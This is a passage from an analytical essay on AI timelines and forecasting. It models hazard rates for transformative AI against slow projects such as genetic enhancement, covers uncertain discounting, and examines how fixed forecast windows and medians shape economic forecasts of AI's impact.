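| 5% | 10% | 8% | 2.4 |
| 10% | 1.1% | 0.6% | 0.4 |
| 20% | 0.009% | 0.003% | 0.006 |

The objection about short timelines is therefore right if the hazard is 20 percent and mostly right if it is 10 percent. Benson-Tilsen's shortest answer in 2022 was that starting n years sooner cuts the risk by something like n/2 or n/3 percent. Starting five years sooner would then cut it by 1.7 to 2.5 points, which fits a 5 percent hazard but is four to six times too high for a 10 percent hazard.

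The gain from hurrying peaks at an annual hazard of about 2 percent, where the average wait for AI is 50 years, close to the time the plan would finish. The gain also shrinks at lower hazards, because even a plan that starts late usually finishes before AI arrives.

The formula also applies to a variant of the objection, that people worried about AI should try to enhance adults. An adult method would not require waiting for children to grow up. If it were ready on the same date and otherwise as good, it would be worth 1.5 times as much at a 2 percent hazard, 2.8 times as much (1/0.358) at 5 percent, and 8 times as much at 10 percent.

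Benson-Tilsen accepts this logic but doubts that an adult method would be ready as soon as the genetic one. Geneticists can learn which variants are associated with intelligence by studying people already alive. Testing a brain implant or a drug takes perhaps a year per result, and there is no strong reason to expect any known adult method to work. He thinks the necessary experiments would take decades unless a very large project ran many of them in parallel. At a 5 percent hazard, an adult method would lose its whole advantage if it took 20 years longer to develop, or if it arrived at the same time but was only 36 percent as likely to work. At a 10 percent hazard, it would keep some advantage until its chance of working fell to 12 percent of the genetic method's. People with short timelines therefore have good reason to prefer the adult route even if they agree with him about its difficulty.

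### Why the median is not enough

All these figures assume that the forecaster knows the hazard rate. Suppose instead that they think it is either 10 percent a year or 2 percent a year, with even odds, and that whichever is true will stay true. The survival probability is the average of the two cases:

S(t) = ½ × 0.90^t + ½ × 0.98^t

The median is 13.6 years, almost the same as the 13.5 years for a constant 5 percent, but the two forecasters disagree considerably about the distant future.

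| Years from now | S(t), constant 5% | S(t), even mix of 10% and 2% | Hazard in the next year under the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 6.0% |
| 10 | 60% | 58% | 4.4% |
| 20 | 36% | 39% | 3.2% |
| 40 | 13% | 23% | 2.3% |
| 50 | 8% | 18% | 2.1% |

The hazard under the mix falls over time, even though it is constant in each case, because each year without transformative AI makes the 10 percent case less likely. The probability of that case falls from one half to 15 percent if transformative AI has not arrived after 20 years. After 40 years it is 3 percent, so almost all the remaining probability is on slow arrival.

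A technology that will be ready in year 40 is therefore much more likely to matter under the mix, where its chance of arriving before AI is 23 percent, compared with 13 percent without the mix. But moving it up from year 50 to year 40 raises that chance slightly less under the mix, by about 4.6 percentage points compared with 5.2. An earlier date helps only if AI arrives during the ten years gained. If AI hasn't arrived by year 40, we are probably in a slow future, where it usually won't arrive in the next ten years either.

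The gain from speeding up a technology by one year is roughly the survival probability multiplied by the hazard at that date. In year 40, the survival probability is higher under the mix than under the constant rate, but the hazard is less than half as large, so the gain is smaller. At later dates, the gain is larger under the mix. Moving readiness from year 60 to year 50 gains 3.5 points under the mix and 3.1 under the constant rate.

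In Benson-Tilsen's example with a method in 5 years, the mix also raises the chance that the plan finishes before AI, from 10 percent to 21 percent, but lowers the acceleration value of having the method 5 years sooner, from 2.4 points to 2.2. (The factored formula applies to each half of the mix but not to the whole, so the acceleration value is the average of the values for the two halves.) A government deciding whether to plan for a generation of enhanced adults should use the chance that they grow up in time, while a funder deciding whether to pay for faster research should use the acceleration value. Because the two can move in opposite directions when a forecast changes, expecting AI later does not by itself make a slow project more urgent.

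About 90 percent of that 2.2-point gain comes from the 2 percent case. If someone accepts the mix, their work to speed up enhancement would help almost entirely in futures where AI is slow to arrive, so they should choose methods that suit those futures.

### Weitzman's result on uncertain discount rates

Economists arrived at the same mathematics through climate policy. They reduce the value of a future benefit by a discount rate for each year of waiting, and over a century small differences in the rate have a large effect on the result. In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, Weitzman (1998) argues that when the right rate is unknown, we should average the discount factors (the present value of one future dollar under each possible rate) rather than the rates themselves.

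If the discount rate is equally likely to be 1 or 7 percent, compounded continuously, a dollar paid in 100 years is worth about 37 cents today at the low rate and a tenth of a cent at the high rate. The average is 18 cents, which corresponds to a single rate of 1.7 percent. Averaging the two rates to 4 percent would give less than 2 cents. As the horizon grows, the effective rate falls toward 1 percent, because the high-rate case adds almost nothing to the average.

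The same reasoning applies to a mix of hazard rates, with the survival probability in place of the discount factor. Averaging hazard rates of 10 and 2 percent to 6 percent and compounding gives an 8 percent chance of reaching year 40 without transformative AI. Averaging the two survival probabilities gives the correct answer, 23 percent. *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates* (Sozou, 1998) made this connection for a reward that might disappear before anyone collects it. A constant discount rate is justified if the hazard is known and constant, but if the hazard is uncertain, the rate should fall as the wait gets longer.

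*A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* gives a version of Sozou's result in which the hazard can take any positive value. If the hazard is exponentially distributed with mean k, the survival probability is exactly 1/(1 + kt). With k at 7.4 percent, the median is again 13.5 years. S(40) is now 25 percent, and having a technology in year 40 instead of year 50 gains 4.0 points. As before, spreading the uncertainty more widely raises the chance that the technology will matter and lowers the value of speeding it up.

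Gollier and Weitzman (2009), in *How Should the Distant Future Be Discounted when Discount Rates are Uncertain?*, set out and resolved an objection to Weitzman's rule. An economist could convert today's cost into future money and average the results, instead of converting the future benefit into today's money. With rates of 1 and 7 percent over 100 years, that method gives an effective rate of 6.3 percent, and over longer periods it rises toward the highest rate instead of falling toward the lowest. The two methods agree once they weight each outcome by how much an extra dollar would matter to people in it, and the resulting rate does fall toward the lowest. This difficulty does not arise with AI timelines, because the overall probability of survival under two hypotheses is the average of the probabilities under each, weighted by how likely each hypothesis is.

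Gollier and Weitzman's result requires the uncertainty to have a permanent component, and that condition does carry over. The mix meets it by representing a forecaster who doesn't know whether the hazard is 10 or 2 percent every year. If the hazard instead jumped at random between the two each year, the good and bad years would average out, and S(40) would be 8 percent after all.

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), a written debate with Benson-Tilsen, Abram Demski says his median for superintelligence is decades away when he has been talking to Benson-Tilsen and single-digit years away when he has been talking to Kokotajlo. If he gave both views some credence and averaged their probabilities that superintelligence will not have arrived by a given year, his median might still be short, but nearly all of his probability that it takes more than 40 years would come from the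 view that it is decades away.

### When the plan and the arrival date affect each other

Benson-Tilsen's model assumes that the delay and the date of AI are independent, a simplification he does not claim is realistic. The assumption could fail if the same advances shorten the delay and make AI arrive sooner. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, expects models to automate all of AI research and massively accelerate biological research, according to the Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*. Faster biological research could produce a working method of enhancement sooner, but children would still take just as long to grow up.

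This kind of link matters little. Suppose the hazard is 10 or 2 percent with even odds, and the plan takes 30 or 50 years, also with even odds. If the two are independent, having the method in 5 years instead of 10 gains 2.3 percentage points. The gain is 2.1 points if fast AI (the 10 percent hazard) always goes with the fast plan, and 2.4 if it always goes with the slow plan. In all three cases, at least three-quarters of the gain comes from the 2 percent hazard.

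The plan matters more if it also changes the hazard. Benson-Tilsen suggests that a credible route to much more capable people would weaken the case for building AGI, since its developers promise abundance and cures that enhanced scientists might also deliver. He doubts that the effect is large, because many developers want money or status, but even a small effect would matter. At a 5 percent hazard, starting in year 5 instead of year 6 raises the plan's chance of finishing in time by half a percentage point. Lowering the hazard from 5.0 to 4.9 percent for the whole period raises it by about as much.

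Commenters on the *FAQ* point out that raising everyone's intelligence could instead make matters worse if more people work on building AGI than on making it safe, and that efforts to get brilliant people thinking about AGI have tended to speed up its development. Benson-Tilsen replies that extra intelligence helps safety more, because making AI safe takes more brainpower than building it. That is plausible, but he offers little evidence beyond his own experience of the problem, and the model assumes it.

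A deliberate pause in AI development would also change these estimates. In the model, extending a pause by one year is worth exactly as much as starting the plan one year sooner, provided the plan continues during the pause. A 20-year pause beginning now, followed by a 5 percent hazard, would raise the gain from having the method 5 years sooner from 2.4 points to 6.6. Benson-Tilsen uses this to argue that campaigners for a pause should want slow projects already under way, since a pause only postpones the danger unless somebody uses the time.

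### Are the hazards now much steeper?

Most of Benson-Tilsen's case for a moderate hazard predates the AI results of late 2026. He argues that current systems get most of their ability from imitating human work and need far more data than people do to learn something new. In 2025 he also cited their poor performance on truly novel tasks. Demski agreed, observing that models tended to make basic logical errors when asked to prove a new theorem.

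That last piece of evidence is out of date. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge crediting Claude with central steps in the argument. As late as July, forecasters had expected a proof in the 2040s, and the week before it appeared they still expected one in about 2035. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing campaigner against building superintelligence, argues that the methods should generalise to anything that can be tested, including improving AI's ability to build AI. Benson-Tilsen had said in August that he never expressed much doubt about AI proving theorems.

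Several well-known forecasts now give very short timelines. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50 to 65 percent, according to Inc. Russia. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Even if Legg's window runs to the end of 2028, his figure implies a hazard rate of about 40 percent a year.

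If that hazard were permanent, the gain from having enhancement 5 years sooner would be roughly one in a billion. But a forecast for the next two years is weak evidence about the hazard in the 2050s. Suppose transformative AI has a 65 percent chance of arriving within two years, and the hazard returns to 5 percent a year if it doesn't. The chance of reaching the end of those two years without transformative AI drops from 90 percent to 35 percent. Every later gain shrinks in the same proportion, so a gain of 2.4 percentage points becomes 0.9. The hazard might also fall below 5 percent.

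Some evidence points to lower hazards. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) gives equal space to the possibility that the skill behind the proof does not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. Naam's figures on real work also point to slower progress. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports a survey of the expert panel LEAP from April and May, before the autumn's results. The panel's median forecast was 2050 for AI that beats the top tenth of experts at 90 percent of non-physical tasks for at most five times the cost. That date corresponds to a constant hazard of a little under 3 percent a year, at which the gain would be about 3.7 points.

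Together, the late-2026 results justify a higher hazard for the next few years and weaken Benson-Tilsen's argument that AI lacks important ideas. They are much weaker evidence about how likely transformative AI would be in year 40 if it had not arrived by year 10, and the value of a slow technology depends on that probability. A forecaster who gives the slow case even a 20 percent chance, with a hazard of 2 percent, would still estimate a gain of about 0.8 points from that case alone.

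### Whether the plan would work

In calculating those gains, Benson-Tilsen also assumes that AI is certain to bring ruin if it arrives before the plan is finished, and that the enhanced researchers eventually succeed. He acknowledges that readers should scale the results down for both assumptions. If AI arriving first has a 25 percent chance of leading to ruin, and the enhanced researchers have a 40 percent chance of preventing it, the gain of 2.4 points becomes 2.4 × 0.25 × 0.40, or 0.24 points. He also grants that 5 or 10 years of acceleration may not be achievable.

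Some reasons for doubting success are biological. Researchers cannot yet make human eggs and sperm from stem cells, which is one step in the strong methods Benson-Tilsen has in mind, and they don't know what would happen to a child whose genome combined very many of the variants associated with intelligence. One commenter on the *FAQ* warns that the variants' small effects might stop adding up, or might bring side effects that take decades to appear. Benson-Tilsen replies that the data show no visible sign that the effects stop adding up within about two standard deviations of the average. But his target is an expected IQ of around 175, which is about five standard deviations above average. He regards that as probably feasible and safe, but says he is still investigating.

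Other objections are ethical and do not depend on timelines. Unborn children cannot consent. Some critics, pointing to the history of eugenics, expect that governments or social pressure will make enhancement obligatory and that people without it will face discrimination. One of them, replying to *New cause area*, argues that well-meaning advocates will have little say in how others use the technology once it exists. Benson-Tilsen answers that eugenics imposed one idea of good traits on everyone, whereas he wants parents to choose for themselves, with affordable access and rules against coercion. He adds that the same techniques could prevent much disease. His aims differ from those of the eugenics movement, but governments may not share them.

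The formula counts none of these harms, so even a large gain would not show that anyone should go ahead. Public opposition can still affect the result by delaying the method. Many countries restrict the editing of embryos' genes, and Benson-Tilsen is unsure whether such laws would extend to the selection methods he prefers. At a 5 percent hazard, a ban that delayed the method from year 5 to year 10 would subtract the same 2.4 points, before any scaling down, that 5 years of faster research would add.

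## What a fixed forecast window leaves out

Benson-Tilsen's model has no cutoff date. It gives less weight to researchers who finish in year 40 than to those who finish in year 20, but only because AI is more likely to have arrived by year 40. Most economic forecasts of AI instead cover a fixed window, usually five to fifteen years, and ignore anything that happens later.

### How much of a slow gain falls inside the window

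Suppose a technology's yearly benefit grows along a logistic curve with a growth rate of 0.3 and its midpoint in year 15. The benefit reaches 95 percent of its eventual size in year 25. If K is the eventual yearly benefit, the total gained by year T is

G(T) = (K / 0.3) × ln[(1 + e^(0.3(T − 15))) / (1 + e^(−4.5))]

This comes to 0.63K after ten years and 34.96K after fifty. The first decade therefore brings less than eight months' worth of the full benefit, or 1.8 percent of the fifty-year total. Discounting at 3 percent a year gives early gains more weight, but raises the first decade's share to only 3.6 percent.

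| Window | Midpoint year 15, undiscounted | Midpoint year 15, discounted at 3% | Midpoint year 7, undiscounted | Midpoint year 7, discounted at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 5 years | 0.4% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| First 10 years | 1.8% | 3.6% | 8.8% | 15.8% |
| First 15 years | 6.5% | 11.5% | 18.5% | 30.4% |

Moving the midpoint of adoption from year 15 to year 7 multiplies the undiscounted ten-year total by about six but raises the fifty-year total by only 22 percent. A ten-year total therefore mostly measures how fast a technology spreads and is a poor guide to its eventual value.

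With the midpoint in year 15, a forecaster should expect more than nine-tenths of the value to fall after year ten, even if the benefit stops the moment transformative AI arrives. The calculation uses the 5 percent annual hazard from earlier, which puts the median arrival 13.5 years away. Multiplying each year's discounted benefit by the probability that transformative AI has not yet arrived raises the first decade's share to only about 9 percent.

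Economists usually report the size of the effect in the window's final year instead of adding up the years, which captures more of the eventual benefit. In year ten the benefit is at 18 percent of its eventual size if the midpoint is year 15, and at 71 percent if it is year 7. But a forecast that AI will raise output by 1 percent in year ten could still mean an eventual gain of 1.4 percent with the earlier midpoint or 5.5 percent with the later one.

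Some technologies also keep raising growth long after most people have adopted them. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, contrast the light bulb, which raised productivity growth only until the market was full, with inventions whose effects on growth last longer. They are uncertain how AI will affect productivity. An invention that adds 0.2 percentage points to growth every year raises output by about 2 percent in a decade and 10 percent in fifty years. A ten-year forecast would rank it below an invention like the light bulb that raised output by 3 percent in total.

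### What the main forecasts count, and until when

Ten years is the conventional choice. The Congressional Budget Office and the Federal Reserve both project US growth of under 2 percent a year for the next decade, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI's phony war?*

The best-known low estimate of AI's contribution also covers ten years. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which he first circulated in 2024, relied on a result called Hulten's theorem. It lets an economist estimate an economy-wide gain by multiplying the share of tasks a technology affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. He expected AI to perform only about 5 percent of tasks profitably within the decade, as MIT Sloan reports. Acemoglu concluded that total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined, would rise by no more than 0.66 percent over the ten years. Together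 the two figures imply an average saving of roughly 13 percent. GDP would rise by somewhat more, between 1.1 and 1.6 percent according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*

The 5 percent excludes any task that AI first performs profitably after the ten-year window, however large the saving. Acemoglu thought that even his low estimate might be too high, because the early evidence came from tasks that are easy to learn, while later gains would have to come from tasks with no clear measure of success. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) observe in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that low estimates of this kind consider only models of about GPT-4's generation. This objection is more damaging than the ten-year limit, because much stronger models appeared within two years of Acemoglu's first draft, well inside the window.

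Acemoglu has since modelled a harmful effect of AI that would appear late. In his 2026 model with Kong and Ozdaglar, people who work through problems for themselves also add a little to the knowledge everyone shares. If AI gives them good answers to their own problems, they make less effort, shared knowledge shrinks, and eventually the AI's answers get worse. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, stress that shared knowledge collapses only if people cut their effort sharply, and nobody has yet measured how sharply they do. Questions on the programming site Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, but programmers may have taken their discussions elsewhere. If the erosion is real, it might take decades to become visible, so a ten-year productivity estimate would miss it and could overstate AI's benefits, just as missing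 slow gains could understate them.

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas chose a slightly longer period. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), they consider growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and call 4 to 5 percent a much more reasonable baseline. They are very optimistic about AI's future capabilities, describe the uncertainty as enormous, and say they are not making a forecast.

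Moll and Imas list what would have to be true for double-digit economic growth. AI would have to automate work quickly across the whole economy, and people would have to keep spending heavily on the automated goods instead of shifting to things that still need human workers or scarce materials. Firms would have to invest and find buyers. AI would also have to automate research, and AI-driven cyber incidents would have to destroy little of the gain. Moll and Imas doubt that all these conditions will hold at once.

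These obstacles differ in how long they might last. Slow automation could delay rapid growth without preventing it. A preference for human nurses or a fixed supply of land could hold growth down for as long as it persists. Moll and Imas explicitly decline to argue about 2080 or 2100, so their essay leaves open how much of the missing growth is delayed rather than permanently lost.

They also recommend thinking about levels before growth rates. An economy that doubles in 15 years has grown an average of 4.7 percent a year, and one that grows tenfold has averaged 16.6 percent. Growth would probably rise gradually, though. If it starts at 2 percent and climbs steadily enough to double the economy in 15 years, it reaches about 7.5 percent by the end of that period and would pass 10 percent around year 21. Someone could therefore accept the baseline for the whole 15 years and still expect double-digit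 growth soon afterwards.

Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) has the shortest of the three windows, modeling the US economy only up to the start of 2030. It describes scenarios of modest, substantial and extreme change but gives none of them a probability. Each scenario sets the share of the economy's tasks that AI can help with, how much of that work firms actually use it for, and how much each use lowers costs.

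In the substantial scenario, AI can help with 30 percent of tasks in 2030 and firms use it for 40 percent of that work, so it is involved in 12 percent of all tasks. It cuts the cost of those tasks by about 36 percent, or 0.45 in logarithms. Labour earns 60 percent of income, so productivity rises by roughly 0.6 × 0.12 × 0.45, or 3.2 percent. GDP rises more, to 8.3 percent above its path without AI, because automation also draws in new capital. The GDP gain is 1.6 percent in the modest scenario and 32.4 percent in the extreme one. Even the modest gain is slightly above Acemoglu's estimate for a full decade.

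The model uses logistic curves for AI's reach and for its adoption. Both curves start from measurements made around mid-2026, pass through an assumed value for 2030, and level off when AI does all cognitive work, which is 62.4 percent of tasks. Korinek and colleagues do not continue the curves past 2030, but their formula makes this easy to do.

| Scenario | Tasks done with AI, start of 2030 | Same curves in 2035 | Same curves in 2040 |
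|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | 13% | 29% |
| Substantial | 12% | 46% | 60% |
| Extreme | 30% | 61% | 62% |

By 2040, adoption in the modest scenario has almost reached the extreme scenario's 2030 level. The economic effects would still differ, because the modest scenario assumes a much smaller saving per task. The curves are also based on the generous assumption that adoption eventually reaches every task AI can do. But much of the difference between the two scenarios in 2030 is a matter of timing.

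Research is an even clearer example of a late effect in the same model. A richer economy spends more on research, and the resulting ideas make workers more productive. In the extreme scenario, sustaining the extra research spending of 2030 would eventually raise the stock of ideas by about 10 percent, but by 2030 the stock has risen by only 0.6 percent. The paper concludes that AI's effect on growth through research is relatively minor. That is right for 2030, when only about a sixteenth of the long-run increase has happened. The model also omits some feedback between research and automation, so the 10 percent figure is probably too low.

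### The case for stopping early

A short window is practical because people can check the forecast. In August 2026, Moll and Andrew Ho bet against the philosopher William MacAskill and two others on whether US GDP per person will grow by at least 15 percent within a single year by the end of 2033. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) gives the stakes as $60,000 on fast growth and $240,000 against it. At those odds, betting on fast growth breaks even if its probability is 20 percent. Without a deadline, the sceptics could never collect. With this one, however, MacAskill loses the bet if growth first reaches 15 percent in 2035.

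Each of the main quantities in Korinek and colleagues' model can in principle be measured, including the share of tasks AI can do and the gain on each task, so data from the next few years should show which scenario is closest. They stop at 2030 largely because they leave out robotics, which might transform physical work later. If economists don't know how to model robots, stopping early is arguably better than publishing a figure for 2045 that leaves them out.

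It also gets harder over time to tell how much a technology contributed to growth. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that US growth has stayed near 2 percent a year for 150 years. Electricity, antibiotics and computers all arrived in that period without visibly changing the trend, though growth may have stayed at 2 percent only because of them. If economists can't determine electricity's contribution from the growth rate a century later, they will struggle to say what AI contributed to output in 2060.

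These are good reasons to publish short forecasts, but weaker reasons to publish only short ones. Attributing effects to AI is difficult within the window too. The J-curve already distorts productivity figures, and the IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) explains that GDP can also overstate AI's immediate contribution, because it counts the huge spending on data centres. A forecast for 2040 can also be tested well before then, because it implies a level of adoption in 2028 that surveys can confirm or contradict. Early data help show how fast AI will spread but reveal little about where adoption will level off, so the long forecast should have a wide range.

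Whether people can act on a forecast of distant effects depends on the decision they face. A central bank setting interest rates has little use for a forecast of output in 2050. Jones looks 25 to 30 years ahead because a child born today will grow up in that time, or a young worker will move through a career. Parents, schools and pension funds already plan that far ahead. Waiting can also be risky because, in the knowledge-collapse model, shared knowledge keeps falling towards a permanently lower level once it passes a tipping point. Action that starts only when the damage shows up in the statistics could come too late.

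Forecasters can also give the cause and the effect separate windows. The Kent Clark Center's *AI and Productivity Growth* asked economists whether the use of AI over the next ten years would substantially raise growth over the following two decades. Acemoglu answered "Uncertain", which is consistent with his ten-year estimate because AI could add little by year ten and a lot by year thirty. A survey described in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) similarly asked about AI's abilities in 2030 and their economic effects in 2050.

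### When readers forget the window

All three forecasts state their end dates, so it would be unfair to say they value later effects at zero. That mistake usually arises afterwards, when someone quotes the number without the date. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarised Jones's article and included the time limit in its title. Money.it's Italian version of the post, *Perché l'impatto dell'AI sulla crescita economica sarà molto limitato?* ("Why will AI's impact on economic growth be very limited?"), gives the time limit only in the text. Jones thinks growth could exceed 5 percent a year if AI eventually automates nearly all the tasks that now hold the economy back.

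The same model can make AI's effect look small or very large, depending on how far ahead the forecast runs. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) describes a paper by Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which output is 4 percent higher by 2040 and an explosion in growth might become detectable some time after 2100. A reader who stops at 2040 will take this as a forecast that AI hardly matters.

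Annual growth rates make the mistake easier because they don't include an end date. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists many forecasts as extra growth per year, such as 1.5 percent for a 2023 estimate from Goldman Sachs. O'Neill and colleagues take the average annual rates implied by several studies, including estimates of a gain over one decade, and extend them to 2050. This makes very different studies comparable, but a slow technology does not add the same amount each year. In the example with the midpoint in year 15, extending the first decade's average gain to year 25 gives 44 percent of the eventual benefit, when the true figure is 95 percent. With the midpoint in year 7, the same method overestimates the gain, giving 161 percent of the eventual benefit.

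Moll and Imas use a model that stops in 2030 to support a claim about the next 10 to 15 years. They note that Anthropic's model reaches double-digit growth only in its extreme scenario. But growth in the substantial scenario is 5.4 percent in 2030 and still rising. Extending that scenario with the model's own equations, while ignoring unemployment and extra research, gives growth that peaks at about 9 percent around 2033 and then declines. Moll and Imas would still be right about that scenario, but by a much smaller margin than the 2030 figure suggests.

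## How a small probability can dominate an expected value

A longer forecast window captures late effects, but it does little to account for an effect that will probably never happen. Whether a forecast reflects an unlikely outcome depends on how the forecaster summarizes the distribution as a single number. Such an outcome can make up most of the mean while barely affecting the median.

### Medians, means and growth rates

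Suppose there is a 95 percent chance that the economy grows 3 percent a year for 20 years, and a 5 percent chance that AI makes it grow 25 percent a year. After 20 years, output would be 1.81 times today's level (1.03^20) in the likely case and 86.7 times (1.25^20) in the unlikely one.

Median output is 1.81, and it would still be 1.81 if the boom were a hundred times larger. Mean output is

0.95 × 1.806 + 0.05 × 86.74 = 1.716 + 4.337 = 6.053

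so the unlikely branch supplies 72 percent of expected output. The mean is a poor prediction, because output ends up near six times today's level in neither branch. It is meant for decisions, where a large gain can matter even if it probably won't happen.

In a more realistic forecast, the likely branch would itself cover a range of outcomes. A 5 percent chance of a boom would then raise the median slightly, from the 50th percentile of that range to about the 53rd. The size of the boom would still not affect the median.

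Averaging the two growth rates gives 4.1 percent a year, which compounds to only 2.2 times today's output. Output would have to grow at a steady 9.4 percent a year to reach the true mean. Averaging rates before compounding understates distant values, as it also does with uncertain discount rates. The boom's share of expected output grows with the forecast window, from 27 percent after ten years to 95 percent after thirty.

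### What the utility function changes

Expected output counts every extra dollar equally, although a dollar matters less to someone who is already rich. Economists allow for this with a utility function, which assigns a value to each level of consumption. A common choice is

U(c) = c^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)

where c is consumption and γ, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, sets how quickly extra consumption loses value. At γ = 0 a dollar is worth the same to everyone. At γ = 1 the formula is replaced by the logarithm of c, and each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. At γ = 2 a person who becomes twice as rich values the next dollar a quarter as much.

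If consumption rises in line with output, the expected gain in log output is 0.95 × 0.591 + 0.05 × 4.463, or 0.785. The boom supplies 28 percent of it. (The 72 percent above includes output the economy already has. Counting only the gain over today, the boom supplies 85 percent.)

An unlikely collapse does the opposite. Suppose the 5 percent branch is a fall to a tenth of today's output instead of a boom. The last column compares the expected loss from that risk with the gain from 20 years of growth at 3 percent.

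| γ | Boom's share of the expected gain | Expected loss from a 5% chance of collapse, relative to the gain from steady growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 11% |
| 1 | 28% | 24% |
| 2 | 10% | 106% |
| 3 | 7% | 719% |

At γ = 2, a 5 percent chance of collapse outweighs all the benefits of steady growth. A forecaster who values consumption this way can nearly ignore an unlikely boom but should worry a great deal about an unlikely disaster. Measuring AI cannot settle the value of γ, so an impact forecast is more useful if it reports each scenario separately and lets readers apply their own γ.

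### What economists expect if AI progress is rapid

The fullest evidence on how experts treat an unlikely AI scenario comes from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities. The respondents were 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters (people with exceptionally accurate forecasting records) and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents eight hours on average.

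Respondents divided their probability among three descriptions of what AI could do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can handle almost all of the freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid scenario, AI is better than people at most cognitive and physical tasks, does years of research in months or days, and runs robots that can help in any home or factory. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as people are today, but firms did not have to be using it.

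On average, economists assigned a probability of 39 percent to slow progress, 47 percent to moderate progress and 14 percent to rapid progress. Their median for rapid progress was 10 percent, and the middle half of their estimates ranged from about 7 to 20 percent. For rapid progress, superforecasters averaged 13 percent and the public 18 percent.

Everyone then forecast the economy once unconditionally and once for each of the three scenarios, assuming it had come true. Each cell gives the median unconditional forecast, then the median forecast assuming rapid progress.

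| Group | Annual GDP growth, 2025–29 | Annual GDP growth, 2045–49 | Adults in the labour force, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% / 3.3% | 2.5% / 3.5% | 58.3% / 55.0% |
| AI specialists | 2.5% / 3.7% | 3.0% / 5.3% | 60.0% / 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% / 3.7% | 2.5% / 4.0% | 58.2% / 54.6% |
| General public | 2.4% / 3.5% | 2.8% / 4.5% | 60.0% / 57.7% |

In 2025, 62.6 percent of US adults were in the labour force. Economists also expected that, under rapid AI progress, the richest tenth of households would own 80 percent of wealth by 2050, up from 71 percent in 2023. The changes they expected were large but had precedents in American history. No group's median growth forecast came near the roughly 30 percent a year that some economists have discussed.

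At least for the near term, the mean growth forecast is not much higher than the unconditional median of 2.5 percent. Weighting the economists' median for each scenario by its average probability gives 0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3, which is also 2.5 percent. Doubling the chance of rapid progress to 28 percent raises the result only to 2.6 percent. Karger and colleagues put 2050 output at $54.7 trillion under rapid progress and $43.7 trillion on the unconditional forecast, so the rapid-progress scenario, with a 14 percent probability, supplies roughly 17 percent of expected output. To supply half of expected output after 20 years, that scenario would need growth of about 12 percent a year. The economists' 90th percentile for growth in the late 2040s, assuming rapid progress, was 7 percent.

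The forecasts therefore stay close to trend mainly because economists expect even very capable AI to have moderate effects. They cited slow diffusion, an ageing population, and shortages of energy and chips. Disagreement about each scenario's economic effects accounted for 16 percent of the variance in their forecasts of growth to 2030, while disagreement about which scenario would happen accounted for 0.3 percent. Most of the rest was each economist's own uncertainty. This contradicts Cunningham, who argued that forecasters disagree mainly about AI rather than economics. The scenarios were broad, though, so two people who both imagined "rapid progress" may have had different AI in mind.

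Averages of medians still leave out some serious possibilities. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' full distributions for 2050 under rapid progress, they found about a 14 percent chance that labour force participation would be below 45 percent. Rapid progress itself has a 14 percent chance, so the chance of both is about 2 percent. In that case, tens of millions of people would have left the workforce. Karger and colleagues warn governments against planning only for the median.

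The respondents who forecast the fastest growth expected AI to bring major scientific breakthroughs before 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study. Some doubted that GDP would still be a meaningful measure in such a world.

The survey may understate the unlikely case of rapid progress. Only about 3 percent of the experts invited completed it, and just two of the 69 economists came from the group chosen for being well known. The survey displayed historical data prominently, which may have drawn forecasts toward past values. It also closed before the autumn's results in mathematics. However, a different panel, surveyed in February, gave rapid progress a higher probability but made similar economic forecasts, so a higher probability alone might not change those forecasts much.

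### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Karger and colleagues capped growth at 10 percent when they pooled the distributions, to stop a few extreme answers from dominating the spread. The AI specialists' 90th percentile reached the cap. Some risks have no natural place for a cap, and Weitzman (2009) proved in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that the choice of cap can then determine the whole answer. He called this result the dismal theorem.

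His model has two periods, the present and a future about two centuries away. Present consumption is 1 and future consumption, C, is uncertain. It asks how much people would give up now for one guaranteed extra unit of consumption later. With the utility function above, the answer is

E[M] = β × E[C^(−γ)]

where β reduces the value of the future for mere delay. The term C^(−γ) is the value of one more unit to people who have C, and it becomes enormous as C approaches zero.

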